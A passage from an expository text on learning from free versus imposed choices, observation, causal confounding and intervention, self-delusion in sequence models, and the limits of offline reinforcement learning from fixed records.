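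In *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, Sidarus, Palminteri and Chambon (2019) had 20 people choose between a left and a right button. One button paid off 75% of the time and the other 25%, and these odds swapped without warning. On some trials, a two-headed arrow showed that participants could press either button. On others, a one-headed arrow showed which button they had to press, and disobeying cost them money. The one-headed arrows didn't point to the better button more often than the worse one, and the payoffs were the same on both kinds of trial. The researchers told participants to learn equally from both kinds.

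People learned more from free choices than from instructed ones. The best-fitting of eight models had three learning rates. The rate was highest after free choices, lower when the instruction matched the button the person already thought better, and lowest when it went against that belief. Learning may have dropped for unwelcome instructions because overriding a preference takes effort, since people also responded more slowly on those trials. But when people agreed with the instruction, their learning rate was still lower than after free choices, even though they responded just as fast. Being told what to do therefore seems to have reduced learning by itself. The evidence for this is modest, because the comparison only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043) in a small sample.

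### Good news about one's own choices

A higher learning rate does not necessarily mean better learning. It helps people notice quickly that the buttons have swapped, but it also makes them overreact to a lucky or unlucky result. Sidarus and colleagues used the same rate for rewards and disappointments, and other experiments suggest that this hides an important difference between the two.

Cockburn, Collins and Frank, in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice* (2014), found that people preferred options they had chosen freely to equally valuable options they had been forced to take. The preference appeared only for options that usually led to good results, whereas a general fondness for one's own choices should have raised the value of bad options too. The researchers proposed that free choice amplifies positive prediction errors but not negative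 ones.

They also proposed an explanation based on credit assignment. Dopamine, a chemical that carries prediction errors in the brain, spreads widely through the striatum, a region involved in learning which actions lead to reward. The brain therefore needs a way to strengthen only the connections behind the action just taken. Choosing an action may mark those connections so that a reward changes them more. The size of the effect varied with a gene that influences how dopamine changes connections in the striatum, which supports this explanation. If this explanation is right, the preference for chosen options is a side effect of a mechanism that usually assigns credit correctly.

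Chambon and colleagues (2020) compared how people learn from good and bad results in *Information about Action Outcomes Differentially Affects Learning from Self-determined versus Imposed Choices*. Across four experiments, they varied who made the choice, how often rewards came, and whether choosing meant pressing a button or refraining from pressing one. After free choices, people had a higher learning rate for good results than for bad ones. After imposed choices, this difference disappeared. When people also saw what the rejected option would have produced, they gave more weight to its bad results than to its good ones. The researchers call this pattern a choice-confirmation bias, because people learn most from results that suggest they chose well. The bias did not depend on making a movement, so it seems to be tied to the decision itself.

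To see the effect of such a bias, suppose one option gives a reward of 1 three times in four, another gives it once in four, and a learner sees the results of both. An unbiased learner uses the same learning rate for every result. A biased learner uses 0.4 for results that confirm the choice and 0.2 for results that contradict it. Their average estimates over many trials are as follows.

| Learner | Estimate for the better option | Estimate for the worse option | Gap |
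|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Biased, keeps choosing the better option | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Biased, keeps choosing the worse option | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The biased learner's estimates are wrong in both cases. But a learner who has found the better option is less likely to abandon it after a run of bad luck, because the bias widens the gap between the estimates for the two options. A learner stuck with the worse option has a narrower gap and corrects the mistake more slowly. In simulations by Chambon and colleagues, the bias improved performance overall, whether rewards were common or rare, so free choice can lead to better decisions even while making beliefs less accurate.

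### Better learning or a bias?

Some researchers doubt that the bias reflects learning at all. People tend to repeat their last choice whatever the result, and if a model leaves out this habit, it can look like a weak response to bad outcomes. Palminteri (2023) reanalysed nine experiments with 363 participants, including data from critics of the bias, and added a term for repetition to the model. The estimated bias shrank considerably but did not vanish, so habit explained only part of what earlier work had attributed to learning.

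In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes and the controllability*, Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) first trained participants on two kinds of trial. In free trials, participants chose between two images, and in forced trials they had to select the image the computer indicated. They then decided, trial by trial, which kind they wanted. A group of 58 people picked the free option 64% of the time, even though its better image paid no more than the forced one. When the better image and the forced image both paid every time, people still preferred to choose, and earned slightly less because they occasionally picked the image that never paid.

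With a second group of 36, the researchers raised the payoff of the forced option in steps while the best free image still paid 75% of the time. On average, people became indifferent between free and forced choice when the forced option paid about 88% of the time. Their estimates afterwards of how often each image paid were fairly accurate, and accuracy did not differ significantly between images they had chosen and images the computer had imposed. They preferred free choice even though they had learned the odds about equally well under both conditions.

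That fits with the lower learning rates after instructions in the button experiment. Given enough trials, a slow learner reaches the same estimate on average as a fast one if the odds never change, but falls behind if they keep reversing. Imposed choice may therefore slow learning without changing what people eventually believe. The bias towards good news, by contrast, would distort the estimates even after long training, and Munuera and colleagues found no such distortion in what people reported. To model people's choices, however, they had to assume that people overvalued rewards they had obtained by choosing. People may know how often an option is rewarded and still value a reward more when it follows their own decision.

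In a third experiment, the researchers weakened the link between what participants chose and what happened. Participants took past rewards into account when they had control, but when control was weak, they ignored even good results and repeated their previous choice. Having a choice was not enough for them to credit it with the result, and they apparently also needed reason to think it had made a difference.

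People seek out situations where their choices affect what happens. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, asked 24 students to choose between imaginary casino rooms with two slot machines each. In some rooms both machines gave the same mix of coloured tokens, and in others the mixes differed. Students preferred rooms where the machines differed, even when the expected winnings were equal. This preference doesn't show that people learn faster in such rooms, but it could affect learning indirectly, because people who prefer them will collect more data about what each action does.

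### Learning by watching

People can also learn well by watching others. In *Neural Mechanisms of Observational Learning* (2010), Burke, Tobler and colleagues had people learn which of two images was more likely to give a reward. Before choosing, participants sometimes saw which image another person had picked, and sometimes also saw what that person had won. Seeing the other person's choice improved their own decisions, and seeing the result as well improved them further.

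The researchers explained this with two kinds of prediction error that do not require the learner to act. The first is the difference between what the other person chose and what the observer expected them to choose. A surprising choice suggests that the other person knows something, so the observer can learn from it even when the result is hidden. The second is the difference between the reward the person received and the reward the observer expected them to receive, like R − Q in the rule above. Brain scans linked the first error to activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the second to activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

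Burke and colleagues' participants had advantages that the carried kittens lacked. They saw which action the other person took, they could take the same action themselves, and pressing a button required no new skill. They also kept making their own choices between observations, so the experiment shows that watching adds to practice but did not test how well someone would do by watching alone.

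## Can watching others show what an action causes?

The volunteers who watched somebody else choose between two images could judge the images by the results they saw, because each image led to a reward equally often whoever picked it. Outside the laboratory, a hidden cause often affects both the choice and the result. For the couriers, that cause was the gate, since they used the south door only on days when the gate was open. Such a cause, called a confounder, can make a helpful treatment look harmful in medicine, where doctors decide who gets treated.

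### When treated patients do worse

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same disease, half mildly and half severely. A treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.8 to 0.9 in mild cases and from 0.2 to 0.4 in severe ones. Doctors treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. An observer reads the hospital's records, which list who received the treatment and who recovered but not how ill each patient was.

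| | Mild cases that recovered | Severe cases that recovered | All recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 45 of 50 | 180 of 450 | 225 of 500 | 0.45 |
| Untreated | 360 of 450 | 10 of 50 | 370 of 500 | 0.74 |

If the hospital had treated everyone, 65% of patients would have recovered, compared with 50% if it had treated no one, so the treatment raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points. But to an observer who has only the last two columns, it seems to lower the rate by 29 points, because 90% of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with 10% of the untreated ones.

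More data would not help, because a million patients would only give the same misleading figures more precisely. Switching to Q-learning would not help either, even though it can learn from anybody's actions. Without severity in the state, Q-learning's estimates would settle at 0.45 for treating and 0.74 for not treating, and the resulting policy would never treat anyone.

### Conditioning and causal intervention

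The observer has conditioned on treatment, which means looking only at patients who happened to receive it. A causal intervention sets the treatment independently of its usual causes, such as the doctors' judgement of severity. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory, writes the first as P(recovery | treated) and the second as P(recovery | do(treated)). If s stands for severity, then

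P(recovery | treated) = Σ_s P(recovery | treated, s) × P(s | treated) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.45

P(recovery | do(treated)) = Σ_s P(recovery | treated, s) × P(s) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

The treatment works equally well in both lines. Only the mix of patients differs.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use Pearl's example of a lawn sprinkler that makes a pavement slippery. The season influences both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. If a farmer looks up the days when it ran for ten minutes, she is also selecting certain seasons and therefore a certain amount of rain. If she sets the timer to ten minutes herself, the running time no longer depends on the season. In a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, her action deletes every arrow that points to the sprinkler.

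### Adjusting for severity

If the records include severity, the observer can get the right answer without an experiment. She works out the recovery rates for mild and severe cases separately, then averages them, weighting each group by its share of all patients. This gives a recovery rate of 0.65 with treatment and 0.50 without.

For this adjustment to work, the records must include enough variables to account for every common cause of treatment and recovery. Even if they do, each group must contain both treated and untreated patients. The observer also needs to know which variables the treatment affects. If she adjusted for patients' temperature the day after treatment, she would hide any benefit that came from lowering a fever. The records alone do not show which variables to adjust for, so she needs some prior knowledge of what causes what.

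An observer can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect even when the common cause is missing from the records. Suppose the treatment works entirely by changing the level of a hormone, and severity affects that level only through the doctors' decision to treat. The observer can then estimate how the treatment changes the hormone and how the hormone changes recovery, and combine the two. Pearl called the conditions for this the front-door criterion. Such methods are useful where experiments would be unethical. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of stress in pregnancy, which researchers could not deliberately cause to study its effect on the fetus. These methods still depend on assumptions that the researcher has to build into a causal diagram.

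### What observation leaves open

Even without data on severity, the records limit what the recovery rates could be. The doctors treated half the patients, and 45% of those recovered. If they had treated the other half too, anywhere from none to all of that half might have recovered, so the recovery rate with universal treatment must lie between 22.5% and 72.5%. The same reasoning puts the rate with no treatment between 37% and 87%. The treatment might therefore raise the recovery rate by as much as 35.5 percentage points or lower it by as much as 64.5, and we can't tell from the records whether it helps or harms.

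Observations alone usually can't show what an action causes, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They use structural causal models, which specify how each variable gets its value from other variables and from hidden random factors. They divide questions about such a model into three levels, called seeing, doing and imagining. For example, seeing covers how often treated patients recover, doing covers how often patients would recover if everyone were treated, and imagining covers whether a particular patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. For every model, there is another that produces the same observations but gives different answers about doing. Results about doing also almost never settle questions about imagining.

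In one of their examples, each patient has two hidden coin tosses. In one model, the first coin determines who gets the treatment and the second determines who recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In another model, patients get the treatment if their coins match, and they recover if their first coin lands heads. The treatment would also cure patients with tails followed by heads, but they never get it because their coins do not match. Under both models, an observer sees half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover. If everyone got the treatment, 50% would recover in the first model and 75% in the second.

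Imagining matters for credit assignment because whether an action deserves credit for a particular result depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an experiment finds that half of patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived in the second. The experiment's results fit both cases, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. An agent that acts for itself faces the same limit, since the action values it learns are averages and do not show whether an action caused a particular result.

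The theorem allows causal inference from observations, but only with something added, such as the assumptions behind adjustment. Two more recent papers try to measure what is missing. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of systems in which a fixed amount of information is enough to answer observational questions, regardless of the number of variables. The information needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of that number, and unlimited observational data does not close the gap. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary systems may be easier. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines models that fit a recorded history equally well but predict different results from interventions, and calculates how much a learner needs beyond observation to tell them apart.

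### An experiment that somebody else runs

In a randomised trial, a coin toss or its equivalent decides who gets the treatment, instead of the doctors. Severe and mild cases are then equally likely to get it, and the recovery rates are 0.65 and 0.50, apart from chance variation. People who have never treated a patient can learn this by reading the results. A learner can therefore find out what an action causes without acting, as long as somebody sets the action independently of hidden causes.

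Acting does not guarantee the right answer either. Suppose a doctor decides by intuition whom to treat and remembers only whom she treated and who recovered. She ends up with the same figures as the observer, 0.45 and 0.74, even though every decision was her own. A standard reinforcement learning agent avoids this mistake because its choices depend only on inputs it can record and on random numbers.

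A randomized trial shows the average effect of a treatment, which may not be enough to choose the best treatment for each patient. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues give the example of a drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients who have it. In the doctors' records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. If everybody took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would, so a trial would show that the drug lowers survival on average. But when the doctors choose whom to treat, about 44% of all patients survive, more than if everybody or nobody took the drug, because the doctors' choices reflect information about the patients that random assignment ignores.

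### When an inclination carries information

An agent's own inclination can be informative in the same way, even if the agent does not know what caused it. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) studied this in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In their example, a casino has two machines, and gamblers are influenced, without realizing it, by whether they are drunk and whether a machine's lights are blinking. The casino has rigged the machines to detect both conditions and pay out less on whichever machine the gambler is inclined to play.

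Gamblers choosing between two machines win 15% of the time when they play the one they are inclined to play, whichever it is. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%, so inspectors assign people to machines at random and find that each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time. The two machines look equally good in both the gamblers' records and the randomised test, but gamblers would win 45% of the time if they always played the machine they were not inclined to play.

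To discover this, an agent has to notice which machine it is about to choose, treat that inclination as evidence, and try both options. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each and measured average regret, the expected winnings lost by not always choosing the better machine. A standard bandit algorithm had a regret of about 150 wins. When the algorithm also took the inclination into account, its regret fell to about 11. A version that started with data on ordinary gamblers' results had a regret of about 1, because the data already showed what happens when people follow their inclination and the algorithm only had to learn about the alternative.

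This is an exception to the rule that somebody else's trial is as good as one's own, because the inspectors did not record what each gambler wanted to play. If they had asked each gambler before assigning the machines, anyone reading their results could have worked out the winning rule. But only the gambler could apply it, because it depends on knowing one's own inclination. Similarly, human advice can be valuable to a learning agent because it may reflect something the agent cannot detect.

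### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

A different mistake can arise when a learner stops watching an expert and starts acting in the expert's place. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. It affects sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it, as language models do.

Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the prize box every time. A record of these choices shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A sequence model trained on this record learns to predict that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both predictions are correct as long as the expert keeps choosing.

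Now the model has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is, so it opens either one with probability 0.5, as the expert did in the record. Suppose it picks box 1, adds this choice to its history and predicts what comes next. In the training data, box 1 always contained the prize when the expert opened it. The model treats its own guess as if it were the choice of someone who knew where the prize was, so it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is still 0.5.

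The error is easy to locate in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. After watching an expert, the right update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle term, P(a | θ), is the evidence from the expert's choice. If the learner chose the action without knowing θ, the choice is not evidence about θ and this term has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

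The learner can still learn from the result of its action, but not from having taken it.

Ortega and colleagues also tested a less extreme case with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, but plays it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Before playing, a learner should give machine 3 a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. With the correct update, that chance falls to about 8%. A self-deluding learner first raises it to 60%, because it treats its own choice of machine 3 as if the expert had made it. After losing, it lowers the chance only to 33%, which is still higher than the 20% it started with.

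The researchers show three runs of twenty plays for each kind of update. In one run with the self-deluding update, the learner played machine 3 nineteen times out of twenty and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In a second, it also settled on a wrong machine, and in the third it found the right one. With the correct update, the learner ended up mostly playing machine 1 in all three runs.

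The same thing can happen in conversation. If a language model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, the guess becomes part of the text it uses to predict its next sentence. People who wrote such sentences in its training data usually knew what was on the menu, so the model can mistake its own guess for evidence that the restaurant serves cheeseburgers.

Self-delusion also affects a popular way of using records, in which an agent specifies a successful outcome and the model predicts the action that would come before it. A robot that uses predictions of what a successful courier would do may choose the south door on a day when the gate is locked, because every recorded trip through that door succeeded.

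### The repair, and when it is unnecessary

The fix is to treat the learner's own past actions as causal interventions and everything from outside as ordinary evidence. A learner with a full causal model of the task can leave out the terms for its own actions when it updates its beliefs. A neural network that has only learned to predict sequences has no such terms to remove, so it has to learn during training to distinguish its own actions from outside evidence.

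Ortega and colleagues propose a method called counterfactual teaching. The learner predicts what the expert would do, picks an action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done, and training makes that action more likely next time. Because the learner experiences the results of its own uninformed choices, it stops treating those choices as if the expert had made them.

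This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the learner does. If the learner goes left where the expert in a recording went right, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which the expert went left does not help, because that expert may have done so for a hidden reason that does not apply here. This is true even if the recordings include every possible sequence. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues therefore considered it an open problem to learn to adapt from recorded demonstrations alone, and argued that doing so requires assumptions about the possible hidden causes.

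The repair is unnecessary if nothing relevant is hidden from the learner. If the learner can see which box contains the prize, its own choice adds no evidence about the prize's location, so conditioning on that choice gives the same answer as treating it as a causal intervention. The repair also makes little difference if the learner's observations soon reveal what the expert knew. A robot that can see the gate from the main hall does not need to know what the porter told the courier.

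### Copying the wrong cue

An imitator can also go wrong when the record includes everything the expert used along with information the expert didn't use. Suppose a courier drives a cart with a warning lamp that lights up whenever she brakes. She brakes for pedestrians, but in the record the lamp almost perfectly predicts whether she is braking. A robot trained to copy her may learn to brake when the lamp is on. It will predict her actions well, but when it drives the cart itself, the lamp stays off until it brakes, so it may never brake.

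Researchers call this causal confusion (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The imitator mistakes an effect of the action for its cause. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because the lamp and the braking always occur together in them. A single drive by the robot would expose the mistake, as would recordings made with the lamp disconnected.

### Learning to experiment from a record

An agent might also learn from a record how to run its own experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Their main task had five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The links and their strengths changed in every episode. An agent had five steps to set variables high or low and see how the others responded. It then had to make a particular variable as large as possible.

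The researchers wrote an expert program that set each variable once, worked out the links between the variables, and then took the best action. They trained a neural network to copy a large record of the expert's actions, without letting the network act during training. In that record, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new episodes where D was the strongest influence on E, or where the strongest influence affected E through D.

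The network earned close to the maximum reward. It matched the expert's choices more closely than several simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. It had apparently learned how to use the results of its experiments, and could discover a link that was absent from all its training data. In a version with ten variables, where a cue showed which five mattered, it chose the right experiments for combinations it had never encountered.

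The agents needed to act at test time to do well. They did much worse when the researchers removed the experimental phase from both training and testing, or replaced it with a phase in which agents only watched the variables change naturally. Less varied training data also reduced performance. The original record covered 1,277 patterns of links. The network handled new patterns less well when trained on 428, and poorly when trained on 195.

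Lampinen and colleagues then tried a harder task with images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. It could first change objects' features to test which one mattered. Here the networks learned much better if they also had to predict written explanations, such as a statement that the reward was for a unique shape.

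Explanations helped even when the examples could not show which feature mattered. In one set of examples, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. The researchers later gave the networks objects that were each unique in only one feature. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and likewise for colour and texture. These explanations supply information missing from the actions and rewards, as adding severity to the hospital's records would, but they help only if whoever wrote them knew the right answer.

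The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The researchers gave it four written examples of the game in which only two of the three features mattered, then tested it on games in which the third mattered. It succeeded if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, most reliably with both. It did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting after finding the answer, especially if the new feature was texture, which the expert always tested last. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt, not how it would usually behave.

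Lampinen and colleagues point out that their tasks involved few variables, no feedback loops and a small set of possible experiments, and they leave open whether the approach would work in more realistic settings. They expect models with some active training to have more robust strategies, and do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

Their results are compatible with the problem that Ortega and colleagues identified. In the five-variable task, the expert learned about each new system through experiments, and the record included those experiments and their results, which were the reasons for the expert's later choices. By contrast, the expert with the two boxes already knew where the prize was. Similarly, a robot could learn a useful habit from couriers who try the gate before choosing a route. If the couriers relied on information the porter gave them privately,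 the robot would learn only to use the south door, with no way to tell whether that was the right route.

Text written by people contains both kinds of record. Lampinen and colleagues note that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. A language model trained on such papers, or on accounts of people debugging software, therefore has access to records of interventions that others carried out, often with explanations. Its training data also include many confident statements whose writers never mention how they knew.

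## How much can be learned from a fixed record of someone else's actions?

A record can mislead even without hidden causes. Suppose the couriers' archive lists every state, action and reward, and nothing outside it influenced what the couriers did. Perhaps they tossed a coin at every junction, or used the same map that the robot has. The robot can then use the recorded results without correcting for hidden causes. But it still can't see the result of a trip that nobody made, or test its conclusions before it starts work.

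How much this matters depends on the archive's coverage of what the robot's own policy would do.

### Measuring coverage

One measure of coverage is the largest ratio between how often the target policy π visits a state and action and how often they appear in the record:

C = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d_π(s, a) is the frequency of the state-action pair (s, a) under the target policy, and μ(s, a) is its frequency in the record. If C is 1, the two frequencies match for every pair. If C is 10, some pair is ten times rarer in the record than under the policy. If a pair occurs under the policy but never in the record, C is infinite.

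To see how error grows with C, suppose the route to a laboratory passes several junctions, each with one exit that leads onwards and one that leads to a dead end. The target policy always takes the correct exit, but the couriers chose by tossing a coin, so each junction halved the share of couriers who got further. At the laboratory, C is therefore 2 for one junction, 4 for two and so on. Deliveries to the laboratory earn a reward half the time. If the robot estimates this rate from 10,000 recorded trips, its typical error is 0.5 × √(C / 10,000).

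| Junctions | C | Recorded trips that reach the laboratory | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 5,000 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 32 | about 313 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | almost certainly none | no estimate |

To keep the error constant, the archive has to grow in proportion to C, so ten junctions require 512 times as many trips as one. This is the worst case for coin-tossing. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that after t random choices among A actions, C is at most A^t, and that it reaches this limit when only one sequence of actions leads to the place in question.

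### A combination lock

Couriers with a cleverer policy than tossing coins might leave a better archive. Xiao and colleagues proved that this doesn't help in the worst case if somebody has to fix the policy in advance, without knowing the environment. Take environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. To get within ε of the best possible return, any algorithm needs a number of episodes at least proportional to

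A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

The proof uses a combination lock much like the route to the laboratory. At each stage, one action moves the agent forward and all the others send it to a dead end. For any policy the data collectors choose, there is a lock whose correct action at each stage is the one they take least often. With A actions available, they take that action at most one time in A. The final action earns a reward that is slightly positive on average in one version of the lock and slightly negative in another. The two versions are otherwise identical, so only episodes that reach the end help to tell them apart. With two actions and 20 stages, such episodes are at least as rare as the coin-tossers' trips past 20 junctions. A uniformly random policy is the data collectors' best choice, because any other policy gives some lock an even rarer combination.

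Starting data collection with a good policy doesn't help much. When the reward at the end is small, a policy that never opens the lock is already close to optimal, but its record contains nothing about the last stage. A learner therefore still needs an exponential amount of data to halve the remaining gap to optimal.

An active learner that remembers which actions led to dead ends can open the lock easily. It needs at most 19 failed attempts to find a way to the last of the 20 stages, and can then return there as often as it needs to measure the reward. But the learner doesn't have to act itself. If an experimenter can place a robot at any junction and try any exit, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, as Xiao and colleagues point out. The theorem also doesn't cover records left by people who learned as they went. For example, a courier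 who remembered the dead ends would have left an archive full of successful trips.

### When the learner has to generalise

A robot with a camera encounters too many states to keep a separate estimate for each. Theorists often simplify the problem by describing each state and action with d numbers, called features, and assuming that the action value is a weighted sum of them. The learner then has to find only d weights. In an ordinary prediction problem, a modest number of examples would be enough if they varied enough in every feature.

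The number of samples needed to estimate how good a given policy is from a fixed record can grow exponentially with the length of the action sequence. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*. They assumed that weighted sums of d features give the exact values of every policy, and that the record covers those features as evenly as possible. For sequences of H actions, an algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples in the worst case.

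The proof uses a world with H levels. Each level has d/2 ordinary states that appear in the record and one special state that does not. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states so that its value is √(d/2) times theirs. Ordinary states can lead to the special state on the next level, so the learner must estimate that special state's value before it can estimate theirs. Its error grows by a factor of √(d/2) at each level, which means it doubles when there are eight features (d = 8). The policy's return is either 0 or 1, but with 20 levels, the only evidence in the record is whether the rewards at the last level average zero or about a millionth. The learner would need around a trillion samples to tell these apart, but could get the answer by running the policy once.

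The missing states make C infinite in this example, but even a small C does not guarantee that a learner needs only a few samples. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, constructed problems in which C is at most 16 for every possible policy and the learner knows that one of two candidates gives the correct values. The number of samples it needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and the number of states can be arbitrarily large.

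If we ignore discounting, the agent in this construction chooses between a safe option worth 3/8 and a gamble. The gamble leads to one of many intermediate states, and then to either a prize worth 1 or nothing. There are two possible worlds.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that the agent can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of the prize from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
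| Share of recorded transitions that lead to the prize | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Better choice | Safe option | Gamble |

The record samples all the intermediate states equally, including the unreachable ones, which never lead to the prize. The learner can find out which states are unreachable only if it sees the same states repeatedly. If it could gamble a few dozen times, it would see whether the prize came up a quarter or half of the time. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this problem over-coverage, because the record includes irrelevant states. They also proved a slightly weaker result for records that contain only states some policy can reach.

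*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) studies a passive learner with even better data. A helper who knows every world the learner might face chooses the data in advance, and the learner sees the exact rewards and transition probabilities at each chosen point, as if it had infinite data there. Values are again weighted sums of d features. In tasks with no fixed end, the number of points the learner needs still grows exponentially with d.

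In Zanette's proof, each action is a point in a d-dimensional ball, and any reward lies in a small cap somewhere on the ball's surface. The number of places the cap could be grows exponentially with d. A dataset with fewer actions than that must miss at least one of these places, and the learner can't tell whether there is a reward there. An online learner needs only d + 1 trials. The chance that an episode continues after an action depends on how closely the action points towards the cap, so d trials are enough to locate the cap, and one more shows whether it contains a reward.

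All of these difficulties disappear if the learner can act, but acting helps in different ways. For the lock and the ball, somebody has to choose each trial based on earlier results. For the missing special states and the gamble, a technician would only need to run the policies in question from the usual starting point and record what happened. In both cases someone other than the learner could do the work, although nobody else may be willing to.

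These are also worst cases, designed to be hard. They rule out a general guarantee, but a particular robot may still learn well from a particular archive. Acting does not make every problem easy either, since other researchers have proved similar lower bounds for online learning when the optimal values are weighted sums of features.

### Pessimism about untried actions

Offline learners can also overestimate the value of actions that don't appear in the record. Suppose the robot can leave by the north door, the south door or the loading bay. In the archive, 70% of departures are through the north door and 30% through the south door, and the robot estimates their values at 0.9 and 0.5. Nobody used the loading bay, but the robot's neural network still has to output a value for it and happens to produce 0.95. Q-learning uses the highest estimate, so the robot would choose the one exit it has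 no data on, and bootstrapping would spread the error to earlier states.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means treating actions as worse when there is little evidence about them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced a widely used version in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a penalty to the usual Q-learning error, averaged over the states s and actions a in the record:

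penalty = α × [ log Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The sum covers every available action a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To reduce the first term, training lowers all the estimates, especially the highest. To reduce the second, it raises the estimates for recorded actions. The penalty's net effect on each action's estimate depends on the difference between the action's share of the record and the share it would get if the robot chose actions in proportion to exp Q.

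| Exit | Estimate | Share by exp Q | Share of record | Estimate after one step of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North door | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 1.07 |
| South door | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Loading bay | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.76 |

The north door now has the highest estimate. The ordinary Q-learning error will move the estimates for the two doors back towards their recorded results, but the loading bay's estimate will stay low because the record contains no results for it. If α is very large, the penalty outweighs the Q-learning error and the robot imitates the couriers, because the penalty on its own is a standard loss for predicting which action someone took.

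Pessimism also makes a useful guarantee possible. Suppose every estimate is within a known margin of the truth, and the margins are smaller where there is more data. A pessimistic learner subtracts the margin from each estimate and picks the option with the highest result. For any other option π,

true value of the chosen option ≥ its estimate − its margin ≥ estimate for π − margin for π ≥ true value of π − 2 × margin for π

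Only the margin for π appears in the final guarantee. The learner therefore does almost as well as the best option that the record covers thoroughly, even if the record covers the other options badly. Similar guarantees hold for whole policies, where the margins add up over the states that the comparison policy visits. Covering what the comparison policy does is a much weaker requirement than covering everything that any policy might do.

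The guarantee is of little use if the record does not cover any good policy. A pessimistic robot given coin-tossers' records of the combination lock would still not learn how to open it, and Xiao and colleagues do not expect pessimism to offer a major advantage in the worst case. They also object that the promising results for pessimism almost always come from records produced by a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy. Pessimism works best on such records, which they consider unrealistic.

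### Large and varied records

Offline learning sometimes succeeds without explicit pessimism. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi trained agents on the complete logs of another agent that had learned to play 60 Atari video games. The logs contained about 50 million steps per game for each training run. Some of the new agents outscored the fully trained agent that had produced the logs, without playing a game during training.

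These logs were unusually informative because they contained everything the original agent had done, from nearly random play to its most skilled games, including its mistakes and its later attempts to do better. The new agents were passive, but the record came from an active learner that had adjusted its choices in response to its results, which the couriers with their coins could not do.

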